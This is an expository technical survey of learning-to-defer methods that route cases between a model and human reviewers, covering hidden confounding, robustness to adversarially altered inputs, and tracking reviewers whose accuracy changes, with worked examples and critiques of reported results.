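Ghoummaid and Shalit's other test used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of child care and home visits for premature babies. The babies' characteristics were real, though one was hidden from the methods, and the outcomes were simulated. The expert was also artificial, and always chose correctly if the mother had worked during pregnancy, as was true for 59% of the sample. ConfHAI improved on this expert only when the assumed Γ was close to the true value. It also deferred only a small fraction of cases, even though the expert was always right on more than half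 of the sample.

### Routing to a particular doctor

Gao and Yin also consider a team of several known doctors, where the router chooses between the algorithm and each of them. A natural way to write the risk uses r₀(x) for the probability of keeping the case and r_j(x) for the probability of sending it to doctor j:

R = E[r₀(x) π(T | x) W Y + Σ_j r_j(x) 1{J = j} Y / q_j(x)]

J is the doctor in the record, and q_j(x) is the share of patients with recorded features x that doctor j saw. Dividing by q_j(x) lets one doctor's patients represent all similar patients. This is valid if patients reach doctors at random, given what is in the records. If the frailest patients go to the most senior surgeon and the records don't capture frailty, that surgeon will look worse than they are, and the weights 1/q_j(x) need their own uncertainty range.

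Suppose the 23.3% complication rate in the example is the average of two doctors who see equal numbers of patients. Doctor A operates on five sixths of the sturdy patients and one sixth of the frail ones, and has a complication rate of 21.7%. Doctor B doesn't notice frailty, operates on half of each type, and has a rate of 25%. A router with this information can send the first group to A. If only B is on duty, deferring is no better than operating on everyone, and the 23.3% average can't be achieved.

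Such differences can be large. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes a study of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers compared how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia with how often they missed it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Splitting records by doctor leaves less data on each one, though, and a new doctor has no records. Ghoummaid and Shalit say that their method also cannot directly accommodate a different expert. For an unknown doctor, the hospital still needs a set of possible error profiles as well as the set of possible weights.

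### Nobody can read Γ off the records

The main objection to these methods is that the data don't determine Γ. The records in the surgery example would look the same if there were no hidden confounding and surgery led to complications in 20% of all patients. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers choose the parameter from their prior beliefs, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

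One reply is to use sensitivity analysis, which reports how the decision depends on Γ instead of choosing a single value. With the extra condition on the weights, the first group of patients goes to the doctors if Γ is above 1.33, and the second only if Γ is above 4. A hospital unsure whether the true value is 1.5 or 3 can still be confident about operating on the second group.

Domain knowledge can narrow the range. Ghoummaid and Shalit note that analysts usually calibrate the parameter against observed confounders. For example, a hospital could leave age out of its model and see how much the odds of surgery shift for patients of different ages. If the odds change by a factor of 1.5 at most, a Γ of 4 would require a hidden confounder far more influential than age. But a doctor's impression at the bedside may well be that influential. A randomised trial would provide firmer evidence, but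 only of a lower limit. If it found a 25% complication rate after surgery in the first group, Γ would have to be at least 1.5.

Ghoummaid and Shalit also suggest tuning the parameter until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. This is practical, but a value chosen to suit the workload may be smaller than the true one, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

The value of Γ that performs best in a test need not be the true one either. Hess and colleagues used data from a stroke trial with four treatment options. To create hidden confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. These deletions correspond to a Γ of about 2 if the four treatments were equally common, but their method performed best with Γ set to 24.

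### Less cautious alternatives

Hess and colleagues reduce the caution by using sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and the assumed Γ allow, as in the last column of the surgery table. They also give a formula for the worst case, so training no longer requires a search for the worst weights, a search that can be unstable. In their simulations, lower scores are better and a random policy scores 0. At a true Γ of 2, their method scored −1.12, worse than the −1.31 of a standard method that ignores confounding. At 10, the standard method scored −0.06, barely better than random, while the older worst-case method with free weights scored −0.16 and theirs scored −0.64. As the assumed Γ grows, the older method quickly reverts to the baseline policy.

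A simple deferral rule can use such bounds directly. In *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021), the system recommends a treatment only if the range for its effect excludes zero, and otherwise defers. *B-Learner* (2023) applies the same rule but estimates the range differently. Ghoummaid and Shalit object that the rule doesn't learn where the expert is strong or weak.

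Their own method, CARED, turns the bounds into costs. Where higher outcomes are better, the cost of a treatment is the best plausible outcome of the alternative minus the worst plausible outcome of the treatment. In the cautious version, the cost of deferring is the worst plausible outcome of the treatment the expert rejected minus the outcome the expert achieved. A network then learns to choose the option with the lowest cost, using a loss adapted from Mozannar and Sontag. In the infant-health test, CARED improved on the expert at every assumed Γ. It did best when deferring about 60% of cases, close to the share on which the expert was perfect.

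Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that CARED's choice for a patient is at least as good as the expert's if the bounds contain that patient's own outcome under each treatment. Bounds on an average outcome rarely do. For example, a single patient either has a complication (100%) or doesn't (0%), and a range of 15% to 30% contains neither value.

*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises CARED for relying on noisy individual outcomes. In its example, one treatment has a plausible range of 5 to 15, and the other, which the expert chose, has a range of 8 to 18. CARED's cost of deferring is −12 if the patient's outcome was 17 and −4 if it was 9. This noise averages out over many similar patients, so it matters mostly in small samples.

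Their alternative, CTLD, sets the probability of deferral to the overlap of the two ranges divided by their combined width, here 7/13, or 0.54. It converts the gap between the midpoints into probabilities for the two treatments, here 0.39 and 0.61, and trains a network to reproduce all three numbers. The system takes the option with the highest number, so in this example it treats the patient. One of the two treatments always has a probability of at least one half, so CTLD defers only when the overlap is more than half of the combined width.

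This removes the guarantee of doing at least as well as the human baseline. For the first group in the surgery example, at the true Γ of 2, the ranges are 15% to 30% for surgery and 20% to 40% for drugs. The overlap is 0.4 of the combined width and surgery gets a probability of about 0.65, so CTLD assigns everyone to surgery. The complication rate rises to 25%, compared with 23.3% under the doctors. CARED's cautious version defers these patients, as the worst-case rule does.

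On average, CTLD did better than either in Li and colleagues' tests. It beat nearly all the other learned policies on both the simulated and the infant-health data, and it deferred less than a third as often as CARED on the infant-health data. Li and colleagues report that CARED deteriorated significantly in the simulation when the assumed Γ was far from the true one, whereas Ghoummaid and Shalit had found it robust at every value in the same design. Each team found its own method the most robust, and both studies used simulated experts to decide the deferred cases.

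## Altered inputs: keeping deferral reliable under attack

A deferral rule can go wrong even when the designer knows the reviewer's error profile exactly, because a change to a scan too slight for a radiologist to notice can alter who decides the case. To guard against this, the designer uses a small ball around each input x as the uncertainty set:

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ}

γ is the largest change the rule should withstand. Published tests on images usually limit the change in each colour value to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

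Overlapping teams in Singapore and France developed defences in two papers. The defences in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) protect a router trained after the classifier. Those in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at AISTATS 2026) protect a classifier and router trained together.

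### Two scans that look alike

Suppose two equally common kinds of scan look so similar that a slight change makes the router misclassify either kind as the other. The model is right on 80% of each kind. The radiologist, like reviewer 1 in the earlier example, is right on 95% of the first kind and 70% of the second. The tailored rule, which defers only the first kind, again reaches 87.5% accuracy. If an attacker alters every scan in this way, the router defers the second kind instead of the first, and accuracy falls to 75%, even though the model and the radiologist answer exactly as before.

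A rule that holds up under such changes has to treat both kinds alike, and the best way to do that is to defer both. The team is then right on 82.5% of scans, altered or not. This rule gives up 5 points on untouched scans and gains 7.5 points on altered ones, so it has the higher average accuracy only if more than 40% of scans are altered. In general, the break-even share is

p* = (accuracy lost on untouched cases) / (accuracy lost on untouched cases + accuracy gained on altered cases)

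### The worst-case deferral loss

Number the possible deciders from 0 to J, where 0 is the model and the others are reviewers. Let R(x) be the decider that the router picks for input x. The cost c_j is 1 if decider j gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise, plus any fee for consulting that reviewer. The ordinary deferral loss is the cost of whoever decides, and its obvious worst-case version is

max over x′ in B(x) of c_R(x′)

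The costs do not depend on x′. Montreuil and colleagues assume that altering the input affects who decides a case but not what that decider answers, and they leave protecting the model's own answers to separate defences. This assumption is reasonable for a human reviewer if the change is too slight to notice, but it is less safe when the "reviewer" is another neural network.

Their loss is stricter than the obvious one, because it allows a different altered input for each decider. With τ_j for the combined cost of everyone except j, it is

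Σ_j τ_j · [max over x′ in B(x) of 1{R(x′) ≠ j}] − (J − 1) Σ_j c_j

If every input in the ball goes to the same decider j, this equals c_j. If the choice of decider changes anywhere in the ball, it equals the sum of all the deciders' costs, including those of reviewers who would receive no input in the ball.

This loss overstates the harm an attack can do, since only one decider handles each case. In one of the paper's tests, the four deciders are wrong on 39%, 46%, 55% and 94% of images. If an attack could change the router's choice on every image, the average loss would be 2.34, the sum of those error rates, although the router can make at most one error per image. Like the rectangular set of radiologists, the loss ignores a link between the deciders. It uses a separate worst input for each one, but the router receives only one input.

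Minimising this loss is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Computing the loss on even one case requires checking whether any input in the ball changes the decision, and each adjustment to the router can change the answer.

### A penalty on unstable scores

Montreuil and colleagues replace the worst-case loss with a smooth one and call the resulting method SARD, for smooth adversarial regularized deferral. It is easiest to follow with a single reviewer. Let d(x) be the router's score for deferring minus its score for keeping the case, so that the router defers when d(x) is positive. The loss on a training case is then

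1{reviewer wrong} · log(1 + e^(d(x)/ρ)) + 1{model wrong} · log(1 + e^(−d(x)/ρ)) + ν · n · [max over x′ in B(x) of |d(x′) − d(x)|]

where n is how many of the two are wrong, ρ sets the scale of the scores and ν is the weight on the penalty.

The first two terms are an ordinary surrogate loss. A mistake by the reviewer pushes d(x) down, and a mistake by the model pushes it up. Without the penalty, the best value is

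d(x) = ρ · log[(1 − a(x)) / (1 − h(x))]

which is positive exactly when h(x) is greater than a(x), as in the tailored rule.

The last term penalises a router whose scores move a lot within the ball. If d(x) is 2 and cannot move by more than 1.5, every altered version of the case still goes to the reviewer. Cases that both parties get right add nothing to the loss, because it doesn't matter who decides them. With several reviewers, the penalty applies to the whole list of score differences.

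This loss is convex in the router's scores, though not in the parameters of a neural network. Finding the maximum in the penalty still requires a search. In practice, the training program takes a fixed number of steps through the ball and uses the largest movement it finds. This search can miss the worst point, so a low penalty does not prove that the decision on a particular scan is safe.

The penalty also explains the accuracy lost on unaltered cases. It discourages the quick changes in score that are needed to send two similar scans to different deciders.

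### What the consistency theorems promise

The main theorem in Montreuil and colleagues concerns an intermediate loss, the margin loss. For a given decider, this loss is zero only if that decider's score leads the others by at least ρ everywhere in the ball. Let "excess" mean the distance from the lowest value achievable within the chosen class of models. For the logistic version of the loss, leaving aside some correction terms, the theorem is

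excess worst-case loss ≤ log 2 × excess margin loss + excess error of the model

If training brings the margin loss to its minimum and the model is as good as its class allows, the router has the lowest possible worst-case loss. The theorem holds for any distribution of cases, but the class of routers must be symmetric across deciders. It must also contain, for any single input, a router whose scores stay at least ρ apart throughout the ball. Common classes such as neural networks meet this second condition for some ρ.

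However, SARD minimises the smooth loss, because the margin loss is not convex. The corresponding result compares the smooth loss with the minimum of the margin loss. The smooth loss is meant to lie above the margin loss, so a difference usually remains even after perfect training. The result therefore limits how bad the router can be, but it doesn't prove that training finds the best router.

The correction terms measure the gap between what one router can achieve over all cases and what separate routers could achieve if each handled only one case. Montreuil and colleagues write that the gap vanishes when the class of routers is unrestricted. This holds for ordinary losses, because an unrestricted router can choose the best decider for each input separately. With a worst-case loss, the choice for one scan also affects nearby scans. In the example of the look-alike scans, one router could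 send everything near the first kind to the radiologist, and another could keep everything near the second kind, but no single router can do both. The gap therefore remains however flexible the class is, and minimising even the margin loss may not give the best router.

### Training the classifier and the router together

In the one-stage method for classification, a single network has one output for each of K classes and one for each of J reviewers. The system takes the output with the highest score and either announces that class or passes the case to that reviewer. A slight change to the input can therefore change the model's answer and who decides the case, and the defence has to cover both.

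Montreuil and colleagues again give each outcome its own altered input. Their worst-case loss is

Σ_j μ_j · [max over x′ in B(x) of 1{outcome for x′ is j}]

where μ_j is the cost of outcome j. This adds up the costs of all the outcomes that inputs in the ball can produce. Unlike SARD's loss, it leaves out the ones they can't produce. But each wrong class counts separately, so an image that small changes could turn into any of three wrong answers counts as three errors.

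The May 2026 version states that this loss is only an upper limit on the damage from a single altered input, and it claims consistency only for this loss. A system could therefore be the best by this measure but not the best against an attacker who can submit only one version of each image. The smooth substitute, like SARD's, is an ordinary loss plus a penalty on changes in the scores.

When the task is to predict a number, the predictor and the router are separate functions trained together. The loss uses the predictor's largest error within the ball, while the reviewers' answers stay fixed. A router trained this way also learns where altering the input can greatly increase the predictor's error.

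Both methods make training much slower. For every training case, the program runs one search for each possible outcome, and each search step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. With A outcomes and T steps, one pass through the data takes 1 + AT times as much computation as in ordinary training. Montreuil and colleagues used four deciders and 40 steps on photographs, which gives a factor of 161. They also trained SARD for 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 500 for the ordinary router, so SARD took about 480 times as much computation in total. They consider the overhead modest on current hardware, which is probably true for their small router.

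One-stage training has more outcomes because each class counts as one. With 100 classes, three reviewers and 40 steps, the factor would be 4,121. Memory use hardly grows in either method, since the steps run one after another. A trained system needs no search to make a decision. With only one reviewer, the penalties for keeping and for deferring are the same, so a team could use one search for both and skip half of SARD's searches.

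### Results and break-even shares

The table compares each robust method with an ordinary, unprotected one. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain small photographs in 100 and 10 categories, and DermaMNIST contains images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses. The robust method is SARD on CIFAR-100 and the one-stage method on the other two datasets. Figures are team accuracy in per cent. For the "altered" columns, the researchers changed every image to do as much damage as they could while staying within the ball.

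| Dataset | Ordinary, untouched | Robust, untouched | Ordinary, altered | Robust, altered | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 17.2 | 49.8 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.67 | 75.60 | 27.47 | 52.00 | 22% |
| DermaMNIST | 83.39 | 81.80 | 30.82 | 71.12 | 4% |

If 10 of 1,000 skin images are altered, the ordinary method gets about 829 right and the robust method gets 817. If 100 are altered, the ordinary method gets 781 right and the robust method gets 807.

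Tampering in a hospital is presumably much rarer than one image in 25, so the ordinary method would have higher average accuracy there. On a platform whose users keep trying to get posts past its filters, the share of altered inputs might well be above the break-even point. That share also depends on the defence, since people have more reason to tamper with a system that is easy to fool. Attackers may also pick the cases where an error does the most harm, which average accuracy doesn't reflect.

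The break-even shares are rough estimates. On CIFAR-10, each clean accuracy varied by about 2 points between training runs. Changing the gap between them by one standard deviation in either direction puts the break-even share anywhere from 15% to 29%. Montreuil and colleagues don't report this variation for DermaMNIST, where the break-even share depends on a difference in clean accuracy of only 1.59 points.

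The accuracies reported for altered inputs are also probably too high. In a further test on CIFAR-10, the researchers altered each image to push the system towards a randomly chosen outcome. This lowered the ordinary method's accuracy to 19.80%, below the 27.47% measured under the changes that were supposed to do the most damage. The first search had evidently missed many harmful changes. The paper's figure for the ordinary method's worst-case loss, 0.75, is too low for the same reason. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the worst-case loss must be at least 0.80, because some change in the ball led to a wrong answer on 80% of images.

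Montreuil and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 images so that the router would send them to a chosen decider. The ordinary router's accuracy was 61.1% when the target was the model, 54.4% and 45.4% for the two better reviewers, and 13.4% for the weakest reviewer. In the first three cases, this was close to the chosen decider's accuracy alone. SARD's accuracy stayed between 62.1% and 64.8% in all four tests. If we use the lowest accuracy measured for each method in any test, the break-even shares in the table become about 14%, 18% and 3.5%.

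### When never deferring is the better defence

On CIFAR-100, never deferring is an even simpler defence. The model alone is right on 61.0% of the images, and altering them doesn't change that, because the alterations in this test affect only who decides. SARD's accuracy drops to 49.8% when every image is altered. SARD has the highest average accuracy of the three options only when between 15% and 35% of images are altered. Below that range the ordinary router does best, and above it the model alone does.

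A true maximin rule would guarantee at least 61.0%, because never deferring is an available rule and guarantees that much. SARD's training therefore produced a rule whose worst case is well below the best achievable.

One likely reason is that the penalty was too weak. For the logistic loss, a weight ν of 1/ρ keeps the smooth loss above the margin loss for every router. Below half that weight, some routers break the bound. The CIFAR-100 test used ρ = 1 and ν = 0.01. In the one-stage paper, the proof requires a weight of at least √(A − 1)/ρ, or about 3.5 for the 13 outcomes on CIFAR-10, but the experiment used 0.002. Montreuil and colleagues say designers typically choose these settings by cross-validation to balance accuracy against robustness. That is a sensible way to tune a system, but the theory doesn't guarantee the result at such low weights. A heavier penalty would presumably have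 moved the router towards sending every image to the model.

The one-stage results compare better with simple alternatives. On CIFAR-10, the best single reviewer is right on only 38.5% of images, so sending every image to that reviewer is less accurate than the robust method, which is right on 52.0% under attack. On DermaMNIST, one simulated reviewer is right on 71.7%, slightly more than the robust method when every image is altered. But the robust method is about 10 points better on untouched images, so always using that reviewer would be more accurate overall only if more than 94% of images were altered.

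SARD also did better in its other two tests. One used Pascal VOC, where the task is to find and label objects in photographs, scored by mean average precision from 0 to 100. On untouched images, SARD scored 43.9 and the ordinary router scored 44.4. On altered images, SARD scored 39.0 and the ordinary router scored 9.7. The model alone scored 39.5, so SARD kept most of the benefit of deferral on untouched images and fell only 0.5 points below the model when all images were altered.

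In predicting California house prices, SARD and the ordinary router both had a root mean square error of 0.17 on untouched data, so SARD's protection did not reduce accuracy there at the reported precision. On altered data, the ordinary router's error rose to 0.29, while SARD's stayed at 0.17. The model alone had an error of 0.27.

The reviewers in the housing test may explain this result. They were networks trained on southern, central and northern California, so a router can choose between them mostly by latitude, and only homes near a regional border are easy to misroute. The reviewers in the CIFAR-100 test specialise in categories of objects, and pictures from different categories can look alike. The accuracy a robust router loses should depend on how many cases lie near a boundary between deciders.

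The robust method's loss of accuracy on untouched data was not always small when the predictor and router learned a numerical task together. In a dataset on crime in US communities, the method raised the error on untouched data from 9.96 to 12.09, about a fifth, and lowered it on altered data from 18.08 to 12.13. In an insurance dataset, the error rose from 7.02 to 7.39 on untouched data and fell from 11.61 to 7.41 on altered data. Mean squared error can be averaged over cases, and by that measure the robust method does better overall when more than about 21% of cases are altered in the crime dataset, or about 6% in the insurance dataset.

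### Simulated reviewers whose accuracy never changes

None of these tests used human reviewers. The simulated CIFAR-100 reviewers are right 94% of the time on their assigned categories (58, 47 and 5) and guess at random on the rest. The DermaMNIST reviewers are right 85% of the time on three diagnoses each and guess at random on the others. In the other tests, the reviewers are models specialised in part of the data.

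When a simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on the category, a router can predict it by recognising the category. These experiments can't show whether smoothing the router's scores would cause a larger or smaller loss on untouched scans with a radiologist. A radiologist's accuracy may depend on details that vary between very similar scans, in which case smoothing would blur useful distinctions and the loss could be larger. The loss could also be smaller, if the radiologist is better than the model on whole groups of scans that look nothing like the others.

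Even with real reviewers, this kind of robustness would not protect against a change in the reviewer, because the error profile is the same for every input in the ball. Mou and colleagues point to systematic shifts in people's performance in radiology, aviation and judicial decisions.

Guarding against altered inputs can even increase the accuracy lost when the reviewer changes. In the example of the look-alike scans, the robust rule defers every scan. If a colleague who is right on only 70% of each kind of scan takes over, team accuracy falls to 70%, even if no scan is altered. The ordinary tailored rule would still reach 75%, because it leaves half of the scans to the model. The model alone would reach 80%.

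A designer can guard against both dangers by using the consulting fee in the loss. A fee of 0.1 has the same effect on the rule as assuming that the reviewer is 10 points less accurate than estimated on every kind of case, which is the maximin approach for a rectangular set with that lower bound. In the example, any allowance above 2.5 points makes the robust rule keep every scan, which guarantees 80% accuracy whoever is on duty and whatever happens to the images. Montreuil and colleagues set fees of 0.05 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to represent the cost of consultation, so their rule already includes an allowance of 5 to 10 points, but their tests kept the reviewers unchanged.

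## Tracking a changing reviewer instead of guarding against all of them

A fixed worst-case rule gives up accuracy to cover reviewers who may never appear. The main alternative is to identify the reviewer, or find out how well they are working today, and use the rule tailored to them. In the example of two radiologists with opposite strengths, knowing who is on duty raises team accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5%, but a wrong guess lowers it to 75%.

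### Profiling a new reviewer from sample answers

In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) have each new reviewer answer a small set of cases whose true answers are known. A radiologist could do this on past scans before a shift. The deferral rule then uses the reviewer's answers to these cases, along with a new case x, to estimate the reviewer's chance of being right on x.

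The method has two versions. One trains a rule for the average reviewer, then adjusts it with a few steps of gradient descent on the sample answers. The other trains an extra network that turns the sample answers into a summary of the reviewer, so a new reviewer requires no further training. This network can also give more weight to sample cases that resemble x, which lets the rule defer to someone who is weak overall but good at cases like x.

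The image tests used simulated reviewers. Each was always right on one class (five for traffic signs), and on the others was right with probability p and otherwise guessed. Training used ten reviewers, and half of those in the test were new. The sample sets held 50 answers for photographs and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. Both versions clearly beat the rule for the average reviewer when p was low, which made the reviewers differ a lot. The advantage shrank as p rose and the reviewers became more alike.

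This approach replaces the uncertainty set with a population. It assumes that the new reviewer comes from the same population as the reviewers in the training data, and it offers no guarantee for other reviewers. When Tailor and colleagues withheld the sample answers, the version with the summary network left nearly 99% of the photographs to the model. A maximin rule does the same when the reviewer may be no better than the model on anything, but Tailor and colleagues point out that nothing ensures this caution in their method, where it was only how the trained network happened to behave.

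Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, found that such networks struggle with reviewers unlike those in the training data. Their own method starts by counting. If a reviewer gets t of n sample cases in a class right, and every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, then the reviewer's accuracy on that class has the distribution

Beta(1 + t, 1 + n − t), with mean (1 + t) / (2 + n)

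The deferral network compares the model's output with the mean and variance of this distribution for the relevant classes. A hospital that already knows something about a new reviewer can start from a different prior. On four medical image datasets, the method achieved a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods when the reviewers were new.

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026), by the same team, traces the earlier failures to networks that process information about each class in a fixed position. Such a network might learn that reviewers tend to be good at class 3, instead of learning to defer wherever the current reviewer is strong.

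The Beta distribution also shows how uncertain an accuracy estimate is when it rests on only a few answers. Fifty answers spread evenly over ten classes leave five for each class. A reviewer who gets all five right has an estimated accuracy of 86%, but there is still a 5% chance that the true accuracy is below 61%. If the reviewer gets 20 out of 20 right, that lower limit rises to 87%. Lower limits like these, one for each class, form a rectangular set, so a designer could use them directly in a maximin rule.

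### Following the reviewer's recent record

Sample answers describe a reviewer at one moment. The method of Mou and colleagues lets the error profile change during a working session by replacing h(x) with h_t(x), where t is the case's position in the session. Tracking this change helps only if h_t(x) crosses a(x) at some point. For example, a radiologist who tires but remains better than the model on a scan should still get that scan.

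They compared two versions with an ordinary deferral rule that ignores time. The first has a separate deferral output for each position in the session. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next and whose input includes whether the reviewer was right on the last deferred case. When the model decides a case itself, there is no new reviewer outcome, so the network keeps using the last one.

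The main test used accuracy curves from three people who had each labelled 200 small photographs and were chosen because their accuracy drifted strongly. Annotator A was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Annotator B briefly fell to about 15% accuracy and recovered. Annotator C improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. A simulated reviewer followed each curve, compressed to 50 steps. The table gives team accuracy in per cent.

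| Deferral rule | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignores time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate output for each position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Both versions also did better on the other two datasets. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues based the drift on a study of tired radiology residents and amplified it enough to distinguish the methods. AUROC, the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 for a general group of residents and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for an emergency department. On 24,783 tweets, with three invented accuracy curves for spotting hate speech, the recurrent version's accuracy rose by 0.88 to 1.35 points.

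Most of the gain on the photographs came from knowing the curve in advance, since the simulated reviewer followed the same curve in training and in the test. Without feedback, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. But Mou and colleagues estimated each curve from those same answers, so this test can't show how the method would perform in an annotator's next session.

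Further tests changed the reviewer without retraining the system. In one, the reviewer's accuracy dropped by 15 points for five cases in a row. The recurrent version's lead over the ordinary rule shrank from 3.33 to 2.43 points for annotator A, from 2.15 to 0.74 for B and from 0.90 to 0.15 for C. Feedback contributed more here, adding 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points to those leads. Yet the version with separate outputs, which gets no feedback, led by at least as much, with margins of 2.80, 1.38 and 0.15 points.

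In another test, the session continued for ten steps beyond the training length. With annotator C, the recurrent version did 1.58 points worse than the ordinary rule when the reviewer's accuracy fell by 10 points, and 0.96 points better when it rose by 10. With annotator B, it did half a point better after the fall and half a point worse after the rise. The version with separate outputs kept using its last output and did better than the ordinary rule in every case.

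For annotator A, feedback kept most of its benefit when it was incomplete or partly wrong, but less than half when it was delayed. Full feedback on deferred cases added 0.36 points. The gain fell to 0.25 points when only a quarter of the outcomes came back, to 0.27 when 30% of the outcomes were wrong, and to 0.15 when outcomes arrived only every ten steps.

These results are better evidence for learning a reviewer's usual schedule than for noticing an unexpected change. The simulated reviewers also had the same accuracy on every image at a given step, but a real radiologist may tire faster on hard scans.

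### Regret bounds while reviewers change

Neither kind of method guarantees anything about a reviewer who behaves differently than in the training data. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a rule that keeps learning during use. For each case, the system receives the input and the list of available reviewers, then either answers or picks a reviewer. It gets feedback only on whether that choice was right. The reviewers' accuracy and availability may change from case to case.

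The guarantee concerns regret over T cases:

Regret(T) = Σ_t (loss of the learning system on case t) − min over f of Σ_t (loss of f on case t)

Here f is a fixed linear scoring rule, chosen with hindsight for the whole sequence. A wrong answer from the model costs 1, and the cost of a reviewer includes a consultation fee. The expected regret is at most of the order

(B N^(3/2) ρ + 1) T^(2/3)

where N is the number of possible answers plus the number of reviewers, B limits the size of the rule's weights and ρ limits the size of the inputs. The average regret per case therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/3). The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a simpler bound of order N T^(2/3).

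The bound holds even for the least favourable sequence of cases, accuracies and rotas, so it is still a worst-case guarantee. It limits the largest regret, as the minimax regret rule does, but over an uncertainty set of whole histories instead of a fixed set of profiles.

A hospital may want something else, such as a minimum accuracy every month. Regret is measured against the best fixed rule, so when every fixed rule does badly, the learning system may do badly too. It may also fail to adapt when the reviewer changes. Suppose reviewer 1 from the earlier example works from January to June and reviewer 2 from July to December. If the inputs don't show who is on duty, the best fixed rule for the year defers everything and reaches 82.5%. A system that also reached 82.5% would have no regret, even though switching rules in July would achieve 87.5%.

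Regret is also a total for the whole period. If a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year and total regret is at most T^(2/3), the limit is about 464 excess errors. The system could be wrong on every scan for two weeks, about 385 scans, without exceeding that limit. The bound does guarantee that, if the fixed rules include the model working alone, the system's long-run average loss exceeds the model's by at most the average regret.

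That floor becomes useful only after a very large number of cases. Using the proof's constants, with two possible answers, one reviewer, B = 3 and ρ = 1, the bound falls below one error per case only after roughly 87,000 cases. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most 5 percentage points would take about 700 million cases. Actual learning may be much faster, since these figures come from an upper bound.

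Comparing the system with the best choice on every case would be more demanding, but no algorithm can keep that kind of regret small in general. Dang and colleagues give an example in which the true answers are drawn at random and every reviewer is wrong. A rule that is chosen in hindsight and may change for each case names every answer correctly. A learning system facing n equally likely answers is wrong on at least (n − 1)/n of the cases, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

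The theorem requires that the relationship between the inputs and the true answer stay the same, and that the sequence not react to the system's random choices. The second condition excludes a radiologist who tires because the system keeps deferring to them. The stated bound also assumes that one linear rule achieves the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case. Reviewers can still change, since the inputs may include the time, but only in ways that a single linear rule can follow.

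Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of order √T, when one option stands out on every case. An answer's score is its probability, a reviewer's score is one minus the expected cost, and the best option must hold at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score. But the answers' probabilities already add up to 1, so a reviewer's share can't exceed one half. With T = 10,000, the best option must therefore be an answer, and the available reviewers together can hold only about 1% of the total, so the faster rate never applies where deferring is worthwhile.

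In the experiments, the system kept sending news articles to simulated reviewers who were good at them, even as the reviewers' specialities shifted. In a comparison on images, with reviewers who did not change, the learning system was right on 65.2% of images and a confidence-based rule on 61.5%.

### A cautious rule can stop its own learning

Every adaptive method needs an estimate of the reviewer's current accuracy, which usually comes from the deferred cases. This is a problem for worst-case rules. If the lower limit on a radiologist's accuracy is below the model's accuracy, the maximin rule stops deferring. Without new answers from the radiologist, the limit stays where it was, so the rule still doesn't defer even if the radiologist is excellent or has recovered from a bad week. Mou and colleagues note the same danger for any system that rarely defers.

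Whether the maximin rule falls into the trap depends on the set of radiologists it starts with. With the rectangular set, it defers no scans, which yields no data about the radiologist on duty. With the original pair, it defers every scan, and each one with a known outcome helps to identify who is on duty. Starting from even odds, about a dozen such scans would on average make the right radiologist 20 times as likely as the other.

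One solution is to experiment. The system of Dang and colleagues chooses at random among all possible answers and reviewers on a share of cases that shrinks like 1/t^(1/3), where t is the number of cases seen so far. This is about 7% of the first 10,000 cases. Some patients would therefore get a random diagnosis, which no hospital could accept. Randomising only between the model's best answer and the reviewer would avoid this, but the published bound doesn't cover that variant.

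*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses experiments more selectively. The system buys numerical forecasts and learns to correct them. For example, a weather forecaster whose forecasts are always too high becomes useful once the system subtracts the bias. Early corrections are poor, so the forecaster may not seem worth the fee, but if the system then stops asking, it never learns the correction. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty and keeps asking as long as the corrected forecast could still be good enough. It judges the forecaster by the more favourable end of the plausible range, whereas a maximin rule would use the lower end. Under assumptions that include linear models of the best corrections and of the resulting errors, the algorithm's regret is at most of order √T log(T + 1).

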